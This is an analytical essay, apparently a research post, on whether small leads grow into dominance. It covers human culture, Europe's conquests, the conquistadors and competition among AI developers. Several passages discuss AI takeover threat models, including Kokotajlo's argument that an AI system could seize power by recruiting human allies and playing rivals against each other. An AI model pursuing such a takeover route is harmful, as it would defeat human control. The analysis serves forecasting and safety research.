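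Henrich also describes what happens to clever adults who lack the right culture. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The explorers ate nardoo, a plant the Yandruwandha also ate, but apparently didn't prepare it properly, and they died of malnutrition. A companion who joined the Yandruwandha survived. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit in Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They relearned these skills only when other Inuit arrived some forty years later.

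The timing also supports the cultural explanation. People with recognisably modern skulls lived in East Africa perhaps 195,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If those dates are right, our species has spent more than nine-tenths of its history without farms or cities.

But learning culture is itself a mental ability, and a small improvement in it may have a large effect. Ngo cites experiments by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how faithfully individuals copy skills from one another. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for ten generations on average. At 95% it lasts for 20, and at 99% for 100. Skills that last longer give later inventors more to build on. A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the total number of surviving skills might rise smoothly even if each one has a sharp threshold.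 Still, the best way to reconcile the two sides is probably that a modest change in brains could have made culture accumulate, and culture then produced most of the power.

### A new edge among rivals who share culture

If Yudkowsky is right, a company with 95% of the leader's methods could have far less than 95% of its power. But rival companies and states can hire the leader's engineers or steal its designs, while chimpanzees had no way to copy what humans had. So the comparison with chimpanzees is evidence that a small change can have a huge effect, but not about how long one owner would keep the advantage. On Christiano's view, there may be no single change worth stealing, and rivals who pursue the same improvements should stay fairly close to each other.

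According to the cultural explanation, early humans gained so much partly because no other animal had cumulative culture. A slightly cleverer person born today enters a world where everyone already has it, and her discoveries usually spread to everyone else. A new kind of mind would also enter that world, but it could start from everything people have written down instead of spending 200,000 years accumulating knowledge, so any advantage it had would take effect much sooner.

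AI systems could repeat the original human advantage if they passed on skills much more reliably than people do. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. Before culture, most of what an animal learned died with it, whereas AI developers already train each model on a large store of recorded knowledge. But a program can immediately get an exact copy of another program's skill, which a person can't yet do. If only one company had such programs, it would be in the position of the first humans with culture. If its rivals had them too, they would be in the bottom row of the table, where both sides have advanced culture and neither displaces the other.

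## Did a small head start give Europe control of most of the world?

Europe makes up about 8% of the world's land, according to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?* The economic historian Philip Hoffman (2012) reports in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* that Europeans controlled about 35% of it in 1800. By 1914 Europeans or their descendants held 84%, a figure that Publishers Weekly's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* quotes from his later book. If Europeans held only Europe's 8% in 1492, the equation linking growth rates to shares implies that their territory grew about 0.6% a year faster than everyone else's until 1800, and about 2% a year faster from then until 1914.

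Land area makes European power in 1800 look greater than it was. Most of the 35% lay in Europe, Siberia and the Americas, and Europeans had little control over much of what they claimed. China, Japan, the Ottoman Empire and most of Africa were still independent.

### How far ahead was Europe in 1500?

In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (2010), Comin, Easterly and Gong recorded which technologies people used in the territory of each modern country at three dates. For the year 1500, they looked for 24 technologies, including steel, paper, muskets and ocean-going ships, as well as the main method of getting food. A score of 1 means a country had everything on the list. The lists differ between dates, so scores can be compared only within a column.

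| Average score | 1000 BC | AD 0 | 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| India | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| All Africa | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| The Americas | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

In 1500 Western Europe was barely ahead of China, one of the richest parts of Asia, and part of that lead reflects how many of the items compared were large ships. It had an enormous lead over the Americas, whose people it conquered first.

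Comin and colleagues also tested whether these old differences predict income today. A country's score in 1500 accounts for 18% of the variation in (log) income per person in 2002. The figure rises to 50% if they use the scores of the places where the population's ancestors lived, which makes a large difference for countries such as the United States. Moving from 0 to 1 on this adjusted scale is associated with a 26-fold difference in income. Technology in 1000 BC predicts technology in 1500, but it doesn't reliably predict income today.

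Their explanation is that each technology makes the next one easier to adopt, as metalworking did for printing. As evidence, they find that a country's past lead in one sector, such as transport, predicts a later lead in that sector even after controlling for the country's average level of technology. But Europeans also used their technology after 1500 to take other people's land and labour, so conquest probably explains some of the link between past technology and modern income.

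The statistics are open to doubt too. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, point out that neighbouring countries resemble each other, so a hundred countries provide far fewer than a hundred independent observations. When they regressed one set of random, geographically clustered numbers on another, ordinary methods found a significant relation 38% of the time. Of the 30 studies they re-examined that link modern outcomes to the distant past, only two remained significant at the usual 5% level. In *Understanding persistence* (2020), a set of slides on the same problem, the effect from Comin and colleagues' study shrinks to about a tenth of its original size after extra geographical controls. Conley and Kelly stress that such results don't prove an effect is absent. The scores are still a useful rough measure of who had what in 1500, but I wouldn't rely on them to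 show that early leads last for centuries.

### A tournament among kings

Hoffman tries to explain how the small gap between Europe and Asia became a large one, starting with the incentives of European kings. A victorious king gained glory, territory or a trade monopoly, while his subjects bore most of the burden. Defeat was rarely a personal disaster, since no major monarch lost his throne by losing a foreign war between 1500 and 1790. The main powers were at war 71% of the time in the second half of the sixteenth century.

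In Hoffman's model, two rulers decide whether to fight for a prize worth P. Each has to pay a fixed cost, b, to set up armed forces and a tax system. He then commits resources, z, and each unit has a political cost, c, such as resistance to taxes. His chance of winning is his share of the resources that both sides commit, so the first ruler expects to gain:

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

If the second ruler has the higher political cost, both choose to fight only if:

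P ≥ b × (1 + c₂/c₁)²

Together they then commit P/(c₁ + c₂). Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10:

| Political costs per unit | Do both fight? | Total resources | First ruler's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Yes | 50 | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | Yes | 33 | 67% |
| 1 and 3 | No | 0 | He wins unopposed |

Rulers in this model improve their armed forces by fighting. Each unit of resources they put into fighting gives them another chance of finding a better gun, ship or tactic, and by the next reign both sides have copied the best one found. A ruler with too great an advantage has nobody to fight, so his forces stop improving.

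Rulers can make steady progress with gunpowder weapons only if they fight often, spend heavily, use gunpowder rather than older weapons, and can get the latest innovations cheaply. Hoffman argues that only Western Europe met all four conditions from 1500 to 1800.

Copying stopped any one European state from keeping a technical lead for long. Europe as a whole pulled ahead because it was learning faster than other regions. But in the version of the model where each discovery makes others possible, every reign adds the same expected improvement however far ahead Europe already is, so the lead widens steadily but isn't self-reinforcing.

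### The price of guns

In *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, Hoffman (2011) looks for evidence of this progress in old accounts. Most gunmakers were small workshops that competed with each other, so if the price of a gun fell relative to the cost of labour and materials, the workshops had probably become more productive.

| Weapon | Period | Productivity growth per year |
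|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt handguns | 1399–1431 | 3.0% |
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4% |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8% |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6% |
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6% |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1% |

Before the Industrial Revolution, productivity in large industries seldom grew by more than 0.1% a year. At that rate, French cannon makers would have become 38% more productive over the 322 years in the table. Their productivity actually grew by 0.6% a year, which made them almost seven times as productive by the end of the period.

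Prices don't reflect much of the improvement in how armies used their weapons. In the early seventeenth century, a French soldier with a matchlock musket fired about once a minute, half his shots misfired, and only 40% of infantrymen had guns. That is an average of 0.2 successful shots a minute per infantryman. By 1750 every infantryman had a flintlock and fired three times a minute, and a third of his shots misfired. Each infantryman therefore averaged two successful shots a minute, ten times as many as before.

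Hoffman had few prices (only seven for English muskets in one set of estimates), and the true growth rate for French muskets could be zero. He also had no comparable series for Asia. Chinese muskets in the early seventeenth century seem to have cost three to nine times as much as European ones, relative to food, but those prices come from an official who wanted China to adopt Western arms. The arms trade is better evidence. Asian rulers bought guns and hired military experts from Europe, while Europeans bought almost nothing military from Asia except saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder.

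### Why the rest of Eurasia fell behind

China invented gunpowder and was at war in 56% of the years between 1500 and 1799, slightly more than France. But the figure falls to 3% if we leave out wars against nomads. Nomads had no cities to bombard and could ride away from infantry, so the best defence was mounted archers, an ancient technology with little room for improvement. China also spent less. In 1776 its government collected about 8 grams of silver per person in taxes, compared with 61 in France and 180 in England.

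Japan met the conditions for a while. Its warlords fought constantly, and its soldiers were using volley fire, in which rows of musketeers take turns to shoot and reload, about twenty years before Europeans discovered it. Then the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country in the early seventeenth century. They kept their guns, but military innovation stopped because they had no rivals left at home and attacking anyone abroad would have required an expensive navy.

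Eighteenth-century India is Hoffman's main evidence against the historian Paul Kennedy, who attributed Europe's success to competition between states. Indian rulers fought incessantly and quickly adopted new weapons, yet most of the innovations came from Europe. Hoffman argues that local elites kept much of the tax revenue and that feuds within ruling families made victory less valuable, so rulers had reason to fight but not to spend enough on war to learn much from it. Ottoman rulers in the same century also raised less in taxes than their European opponents, and had long divided their efforts between guns, cavalry and galleys.

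Distance made it harder to catch up. To adopt a new French method of boring cannons from solid metal, Spain needed both the Swiss cannon founder who had perfected it and the team of skilled workers he insisted on bringing. The workers faced heavy penalties if they left. Moving such a team to India or China would have been far harder.

The model fits these cases well, but Hoffman already knew how they had turned out. Nobody can observe a ruler's political costs, so Hoffman infers them largely from tax revenue. There are also only a handful of regions to compare, so other explanations could fit equally well.

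### Europeans in Asia before 1800

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that historians have wrongly projected Europe's nineteenth-century dominance back onto earlier centuries. Before the late eighteenth century, Europeans in Asia and Africa mostly held ports and islands, where they stayed because local rulers tolerated them. Their expeditions were small and often private, unlike the large armies that fought in Europe. They also depended on local allies and, in the Americas, on disease.

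Europeans did lose to Asian powers. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686 and had to ask for a pardon and pay a fine. In 1662 the Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong took the main Dutch fortress on Taiwan. But he needed a nine-month siege and about 25,000 men to defeat a much smaller garrison, which fits Hoffman's claim that European fortresses let a few men hold a place for a long time.

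Sharman and Hoffman agree on more of the facts than one might expect. Both say that Europeans sent no huge armies abroad before the nineteenth century. Sharman's deeper objection is that war is hard to learn from, because the outcome of a battle has many causes and rulers can't easily tell which of their choices mattered. This seems right about strategy but less so about weapons. The Frankfurt gunsmiths, who made handguns cheaper by using less copper, would have found out quickly if a barrel was too thin.

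Bengal was the turning point in India, and local allies were decisive there. At Plassey in 1757, the East India Company's army of about 3,000, most of them Indian, faced around 50,000 men. The opposing commander, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to change sides. The company then gained control of Bengal's taxes and used them to hire more Indian soldiers. By 1803, according to the historian William Dalrymple, it had nearly 200,000. Each conquest helped pay for the next, so the company's lead reinforced itself, unlike the arms race in Hoffman's model.

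### Other starting points

Hoffman doesn't try to explain why Eurasians had steel and horses when Native Americans had neither. Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), traces this to a difference that was large from the start. Of the 14 species of large mammal that people domesticated before the twentieth century, 13 came from Eurasia or North Africa. Farm animals and better crops supported larger populations, which produced more inventions. The animals also exposed people to diseases that later killed Native Americans in huge numbers. But as Hoffman points out, people in China and Japan had the same biological advantages, so Diamond's main argument can't explain why it was Europeans who crossed the Atlantic.

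Explanations of Europe's lead over Asia tend to start from a smaller advantage. Geoffrey Parker's *The Military Revolution* (1988) starts with improvements in guns, fortresses and warships, which an arms race then magnified. *The Rise of Europe* (2005), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, starts with a modest difference in institutions. English and Dutch merchants already had some protection from their rulers, and profits from Atlantic trade made them strong enough to demand more. The Spanish and Portuguese crowns controlled the trade more tightly, so merchants there gained less power from it.

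Joel Mokyr gives ideas the largest role. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he describes a few thousand scholars and inventors who exchanged letters across borders and believed that knowledge of nature should be useful. A thinker who offended one ruler could move to another's territory. The group's discoveries made further discoveries easier. Mokyr's account fits the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries much better than the first conquests. Cortés reached Mexico a century before Francis Bacon, one of the founders of this culture, published his main work.

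In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argues that Europe had almost no economic head start, since the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until well into the eighteenth century. Britain then benefited from two large windfalls, easily reached coal and land in the Americas. By 1830, replacing Britain's imported cotton with wool would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture, more than all of the country's farmland. However, Europeans already had to be good at conquest to get the American land, and Hoffman notes that Pomeranz accepts Europe's lead in military technology.

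The dates suggest that more than one of these explanations is right. European territory, relative to everyone else's, expanded more than three times as fast after 1800 as before. By then, industry was producing steamships and better rifles, and medicine was making tropical Africa less deadly to Europeans. Hoffman's tournament may explain why Europeans had the best guns in 1750, but industrialisation probably better explains why they could conquer most of Africa and force open China's ports.

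### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 167 men faced an Inca army that Arab News puts at 5,000 to 6,000 and captured the emperor, Atahualpa.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo uses these cases to challenge a simple model of military takeover, in which a conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined. He thinks the Spaniards had better technology, though not overwhelmingly so, and more experience of this kind of conquest. They also got local people to do most of the fighting. He argues that an AI system could therefore take over without miraculous weapons if it were good enough at recruiting human allies and playing its opponents off against each other.

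One objection is that disease did most of the work. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the emperor who had just driven Cortés out. An epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father too, which set off a civil war that was only just ending when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that disease can't account for the scale of these victories. If 500 invaders face 500,000 potential soldiers and disease kills 90% of them, the invaders are still outnumbered 100 to one. But an epidemic can reduce a state's power by more than it reduces its population, because the survivors may have no working government. (The arithmetic also exaggerates the early losses. Most of the fall in Mexico's population came after the conquest.)

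Counting only the Spaniards also understates the size of Cortés's army. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Aztec rule fought beside him in the final siege. In effect, he joined a local war and tipped the balance, which is much easier than conquering an empire with 500 men. Kokotajlo can fairly answer that the Spaniards, not the Tlaxcalans, ended up ruling Mexico. The local cities were rivals, while the Spaniards got reinforcements from overseas and suffered far less from the epidemics.

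We also remember the expeditions that succeeded more readily than those that failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four of them survived. Spain didn't conquer the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. Cases like these make a few spectacular victories weaker evidence of what a typical small force could do.

I think the most serious problem is that the technological gap was not small. The Aztecs had no steel armour, horses, steel weapons or guns. Kokotajlo's list of forecasts, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, ranks these in that order of importance for Cortés's conquest, though with only 20% confidence in the exact ranking.

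In Kokotajlo's third case, the gap was much narrower. Between 1507 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured key ports around the Indian Ocean, including Goa and Malacca. Disease did not help him. But he failed to take Aden in 1513, and he never conquered a large Asian state. The three cases are good evidence that a small group can gain power far beyond its numbers when its opponents are divided, but poor evidence that it can take over an empire with only a slight advantage in technology.

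### Was the advantage in thinking?

Hoffman's model assumes that rulers everywhere have the same chance of an innovation for each unit of resources they spend on war, so it doesn't require Europeans to have been any cleverer. Japan is the clearest support for that assumption. The Japanese were ahead of Europe in volley fire, but when peace removed the reason to continue, they stopped innovating within a generation or so, which is too fast for their intelligence to have changed.

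Europeans did have an advantage in what they had learned. In the seventeenth century, Chinese emperors asked Jesuit missionaries to help them make better cannons. Chinese craftsmen cast the guns, and were probably at least as skilled as the best European founders. The missionaries contributed books on how to design and test cannons, based on experience from European wars. Pizarro had a similar advantage over Atahualpa, an able ruler who had just won a civil war. Pizarro knew how Cortés had seized the Aztec emperor, while Atahualpa had never met a European army.

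This counts as a cognitive edge if the term includes accumulated knowledge, but incentives and institutions did much to create it. Europeans learned more about gunpowder because their kings kept fighting similar opponents and could tax their subjects heavily enough to pay for the wars.

Luck also mattered, especially in the Americas, where diseases that neither side understood did much to decide the outcome. Hoffman suggests that if the Mongols had not conquered China, it might have stayed divided into rival states and kept its lead in gunpowder. The economist Dietz Vollrath discusses Hoffman's four conditions under the heading "Dumb Luck in Historical Development", according to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

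Japan later provided a second test. In 1853 American warships arrived off its coast, and its leaders again had foreign rivals they couldn't ignore. They bought weapons, hired foreign experts, rebuilt the tax system and introduced conscription. Japan's military technology had barely advanced in the two and a half centuries before, but after only about fifty years of catching up, the country defeated Russia in 1905.

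## Would a lead in AI grow or shrink?

Japan had about fifty years to catch up with the powers that forced open its ports. A country that fell behind in AI might have much less. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) defines the "dominance doctrine" as the prediction that whoever first builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) will gain overwhelming military and economic superiority. Most versions rely on a sudden jump in capability, but Daniel Kokotajlo tried to show that gradual progress could have the same result.

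### Thirty years or four months

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) starts from Paul Christiano's expectation that the arrival of advanced AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times as fast. He argues that since industrialisation began, a 30-year lead in technology would have been enough to conquer everyone else. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. No great power ever got that far ahead of all the others. But if progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years should give the same advantage as 30 years did, and companies often have leads of that length.

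Kokotajlo also argues that the lead could last because each project can build on all the public ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas to build on and pulls further ahead of the second. It can do this even if the rest of the world makes more discoveries in total. Spies and leakers would still work at human speed. He put the chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a gradual transition at 30% or more.

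The historical part of this argument is shaky. One reader replied that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel, because the world of 1910 couldn't have supplied enough. The reader also pointed out that the United States lost politically in Afghanistan despite an enormous technological lead.

### Two cars on a ramp

Kokotajlo himself later found a worse problem, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that share nothing to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. If both accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the first car is 13.5 metres ahead when the second starts, and more than 100 metres ahead ten seconds later. The distance has grown almost eightfold, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

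Real projects share a great deal, which Kokotajlo compares to a strong wind pushing both cars. Suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year, 90 from public research and 10 from its own secret work. The follower gains the same 90 and finds 9 of its own. If the leader is 100 ideas ahead, the follower needs about a year to reach the leader's present level. If all research then becomes ten times as fast, the leader will be 110 ideas ahead after a year, but the follower will be gaining 990 a year and could cover that distance in about six weeks.

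Keeping a three-year lead while progress speeds up tenfold is therefore about as hard as it was in the twentieth century to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one. Today's AI developers are a few months apart. If progress became ten times as fast for all of them, an eight-month lead would shrink to about 24 days.

Kokotajlo accepts that this reverses much of his original argument. He still thinks one company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the research that matters for power. That seems to overstate the company's chances. If the leader gained 300 of its 1,000 ideas a year from secret work and the follower gained 200, a lead of 100 ideas would grow to 400 in three years, which is still only about five months of progress. A private lead would grow much faster if the secret ideas sped up research, as they might if they led to better AI researchers.

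### Companies that sell and companies that hoard

Christiano's main objection was that a company that sells its technology can spend the revenue on more research, while one that keeps its technology to itself has to rely on its investors' money. Suppose each spends $10 billion on research in the first year, after which the first company's budget doubles every year and the second's stays the same. After four years, the first has spent $150 billion and the second $40 billion. In a very fast-growing economy, even a rich investor who didn't share in the growth would soon have too little money to keep the second company competitive.

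A company can avoid part of this problem by selling the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Developers of closed AI models do the same, although customers can still copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

The starting size of the project matters too. Christiano's billion-dollar project would have to double about seventeen times relative to everyone else to match the world's output. Kokotajlo's 30-year figure came from great powers, which needed only a few doublings.

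Christiano accepts that a major state could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this could happen faster if progress accelerates. A state can tax a trading economy and spend the money on a secret project, so it doesn't have to choose between revenue and secrecy. Kokotajlo replies that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company using AI to take over a government from inside, through lobbying and activism, rather than fighting it.

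### Could a country outgrow everyone else?

In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers whether a state could become dominant through economic growth alone. If an economy's growth rate rose with its size, a state would need more than half of world output to do this, and the United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Davidson estimates that a comparable rise, taking the ratio of American output to everyone else's from 1:3 to 8:3, would bring the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

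No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson thinks a leader might accept the loss. If its economy were doubling every year or faster, it could recover quickly and then keep its larger share. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

The objection that worries Davidson most is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Even if American companies had the best AI, most of the world's factories and workers would be elsewhere. The companies would earn more by helping a German manufacturer design and build robots than by refusing, and other firms in Germany could then study the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a well-coordinated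 effort to block copying. He thinks such an effort is most likely to come from an alliance that already restricts exports to its rivals, or from a small group that has seized power.

Members of such an alliance would have reason to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow their 25 former allies. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this hesitation.

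A leader might also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so almost all of it is still unclaimed. A country that captured most of it while ahead could stay ahead even after its rivals had learned everything it knew. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

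A single company would find this much harder. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To pass that total in nine months, a company that started with $1 trillion of machines would need them to double their own number every month. Davidson's estimate for the period just after human-level AI is closer to one doubling a year, which would give the company about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He has since become less sceptical that one company could do it, because it might first use AI to improve its software enormously.

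### A model with three gaps

Sytsma's model for RAND follows a leading and a following bloc of countries. It measures three gaps between them on the logarithmic scale used earlier for a single gap. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more widely the leader uses AI. The hardware gap, h, is how many more chips and data centres it has. The leader begins with an advantage that lasts from 3 to 24 months. Once that has ended, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change like this:

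dx/dt = a₁x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + a₂z

The coefficients a₁ and a₂ are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself, so they are negative if copying closes it. β measures how much wider use improves the technology, for instance by producing data to learn from, and ρ measures how much better technology leads to wider use. Even if a₁ and a₂ are both negative, the gaps grow if:

βρ > a₁ × a₂

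If hardware is scarce, the leader can deploy more AI only by building more data centres, which it pays for out of its higher income. The hardware gap has its own rate, a₃, and μ measures how much extra income adds to hardware. When investment responds quickly, the gaps now grow if:

βμ > a₁ × (a₃ + μ)

In Sytsma's "stable gap" example, each gap would shrink by 15% a year by itself, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, βρ is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is more than the copying term of 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the gaps grow, eventually by about 13% a year. With scarce hardware, βμ is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which is less than 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so the gaps shrink, but only by about 2% a year. At that rate, a log gap would take more than thirty years to halve.

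This case is close to the boundary. If the leader invested slightly more of its extra income in hardware, raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065, the gaps would grow even when hardware is scarce. A shortage of chips can therefore slow the leader at first and later protect it, because the richer bloc can afford to build more.

### What the simulations assumed

Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 random combinations of coefficients. In about 20% of the runs, the gaps shrank. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gaps grew more slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. That is far from dominance, and is roughly what a growth advantage of 1.3 percentage points a year would produce.

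In 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, a₁ was positive, meaning that having a lead in technology made the lead grow. Sytsma interprets a positive a₁ as AI that improves AI. But he sampled a₁ uniformly between −0.30 and +0.50, and five-eighths of that range is positive. Every run with a positive a₁ diverges, because none of the other coefficients in the sampled ranges can prevent it, so he assumed most of the divergence when he chose the range for a₁.

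The ranges let us estimate how the two kinds of run differed.

| Outcome after 20 years | Runs where a technology lead feeds itself (about 2,500) | Other runs (about 1,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps shrink | 0% | 56% |
| Gaps grow, but to less than a hundredfold difference in income | 22% | 38% |
| Hundredfold difference in income | 78% | 5% |

If copying by itself closes a technology gap, convergence is slightly more likely than divergence in the model. Extreme dominance is rare, but it occurred in 82 runs, almost always because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware.

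The upper limit of 0.50 for a₁ also depends on guesses. Sytsma takes an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. He assumes that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.21.

A longer head start hardly changed how many runs converged. But when investment responded quickly, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a 3-month head start to 62% with a 24-month one. As in the one-gap equation, the feedback determines whether a lead grows into dominance, and the size of the lead affects how soon that happens.

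### When does AI research feed itself?

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a condition for AI research to feed itself that resembles the one for Fermi's reactor:

R = χa/σ

Here, a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of AI research. χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and release to reach the next generation of models. σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. If an improvement could raise productivity by 6%, half of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 2% harder, R is 1.5 and improvements build on each other. If further progress becomes 4% harder, R is 0.75 and the effect dies out.

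Hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress but doesn't change R in the basic version of this model. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that AI research has started to speed itself up. The time it takes to develop a new AI model also limits the speed of the feedback. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes half a year to affect later research, its effect can't double in less than about ten months. Burtsev expects R to fall again as an approach runs out of easy discoveries, though a new approach could raise it.

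Improvements in AI can lead to more and more improvements without widening any one company's lead. Suppose each improvement at one of two labs leads to 0.7 of a further improvement at that lab and 0.5 at the other. Neither lab could sustain the process alone. But if the first lab makes one improvement, the two labs add 0.7 and 0.5 in the next round, and 0.74 and 0.70 in the round after. The total per round rises from 1 to 1.2 to 1.44, while the difference between the labs' improvements per round falls from 1 to 0.2 to 0.04.

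In Burtsev's example, three labs that exchange ideas freely get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three closed labs take 6.1 years and their capabilities diverge. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that RAND's assumption about a₁ is stronger than it looks, because it requires both that AI can speed up research and that the leader keeps much of the benefit to itself.

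### How much does AI speed up AI research now?

AI already does a lot of work for AI developers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, though the paper gives reasons to think the estimate is too high. In an April 2026 comparison, the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

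Speeding up individual tasks doesn't speed up the whole process equally. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that finding out whether a new algorithm really improved a model takes a long time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that companies may need more and more automation just to maintain the present pace, because the problems get harder. It also notes that the most useful data belong to the companies, whose researchers have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution.

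Estimates of the feedback depend on what they count. According to *TasteVal* (2026), an earlier estimate based on researchers' reported productivity gains put the feedback too low for progress in algorithms to sustain itself. That estimate left out research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. Better choices get more progress out of the same computing power, so self-sustaining progress is easier to reach when research taste is counted. *TasteVal* measured research taste on small tasks that run on a single chip and give quick, clear results. Its estimate of the effect assumes that research taste improves just as fast in large-scale research, where experiments are slower and more expensive.

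Forecasts vary widely. In August 2025, experts and experienced forecasters gave an 8% to 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

On current evidence, AI research looks likely to speed up, but whether the leader's advantage will grow is less clear. Companies sell many of the tools that speed up their own research, so rivals get a similar boost a few months later. It would be stronger evidence of a self-reinforcing lead if a company's unreleased models sped up its research much more than anything its rivals could buy.

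### Theft, sabotage and deterrence

If a rival steals the leader's best model every six months, its models will never be much more than six months behind, however much AI speeds up the leader's research. But theft may become harder. A commenter on the Forethought analysis argues that once AI systems have replaced human researchers, hardly anyone will be left for a spy to recruit. The leader could also use its better AI to defend its computers. On that view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world unless other countries attacked it or cut off its trade.

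Sabotage requires less skill than imitation. A rival that can't build an equally good model may still be able to damage the leader's data centres or interfere with its power supply. In the equations, sabotage lowers the leader's level instead of raising the follower's, so it can work even when copying is too slow.

Sytsma simulated a package of measures that slows the leader's research and limits its hardware once its income is five times the follower's. In runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the strongest version prevented it 93% of the time if a technology lead didn't reinforce itself, but only 12% of the time if it did. Runs with a self-reinforcing technology lead typically took about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap, though some took only three. Runs without one took about 14.5 years. Starting the measures earlier helped, but a follower has little reason to act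 against a lead that still looks small and may disappear.

Nuclear weapons also limit what a leading country can do with greater wealth. A country 100 times poorer can still deter an attack if it can reliably retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or make a perfect missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if the attacker had superintelligence.

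The fear could be dangerous even if Fearon is right. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile stockpile, so governments may disagree about who is ahead. A government that expects to lose its deterrent within a year has a reason to act before then. Rendall and colleagues therefore argue that a race for superintelligence makes war more likely. They say the United States should avoid provoking a race, since China doesn't yet seem intent on one.

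### Can rivals combine?

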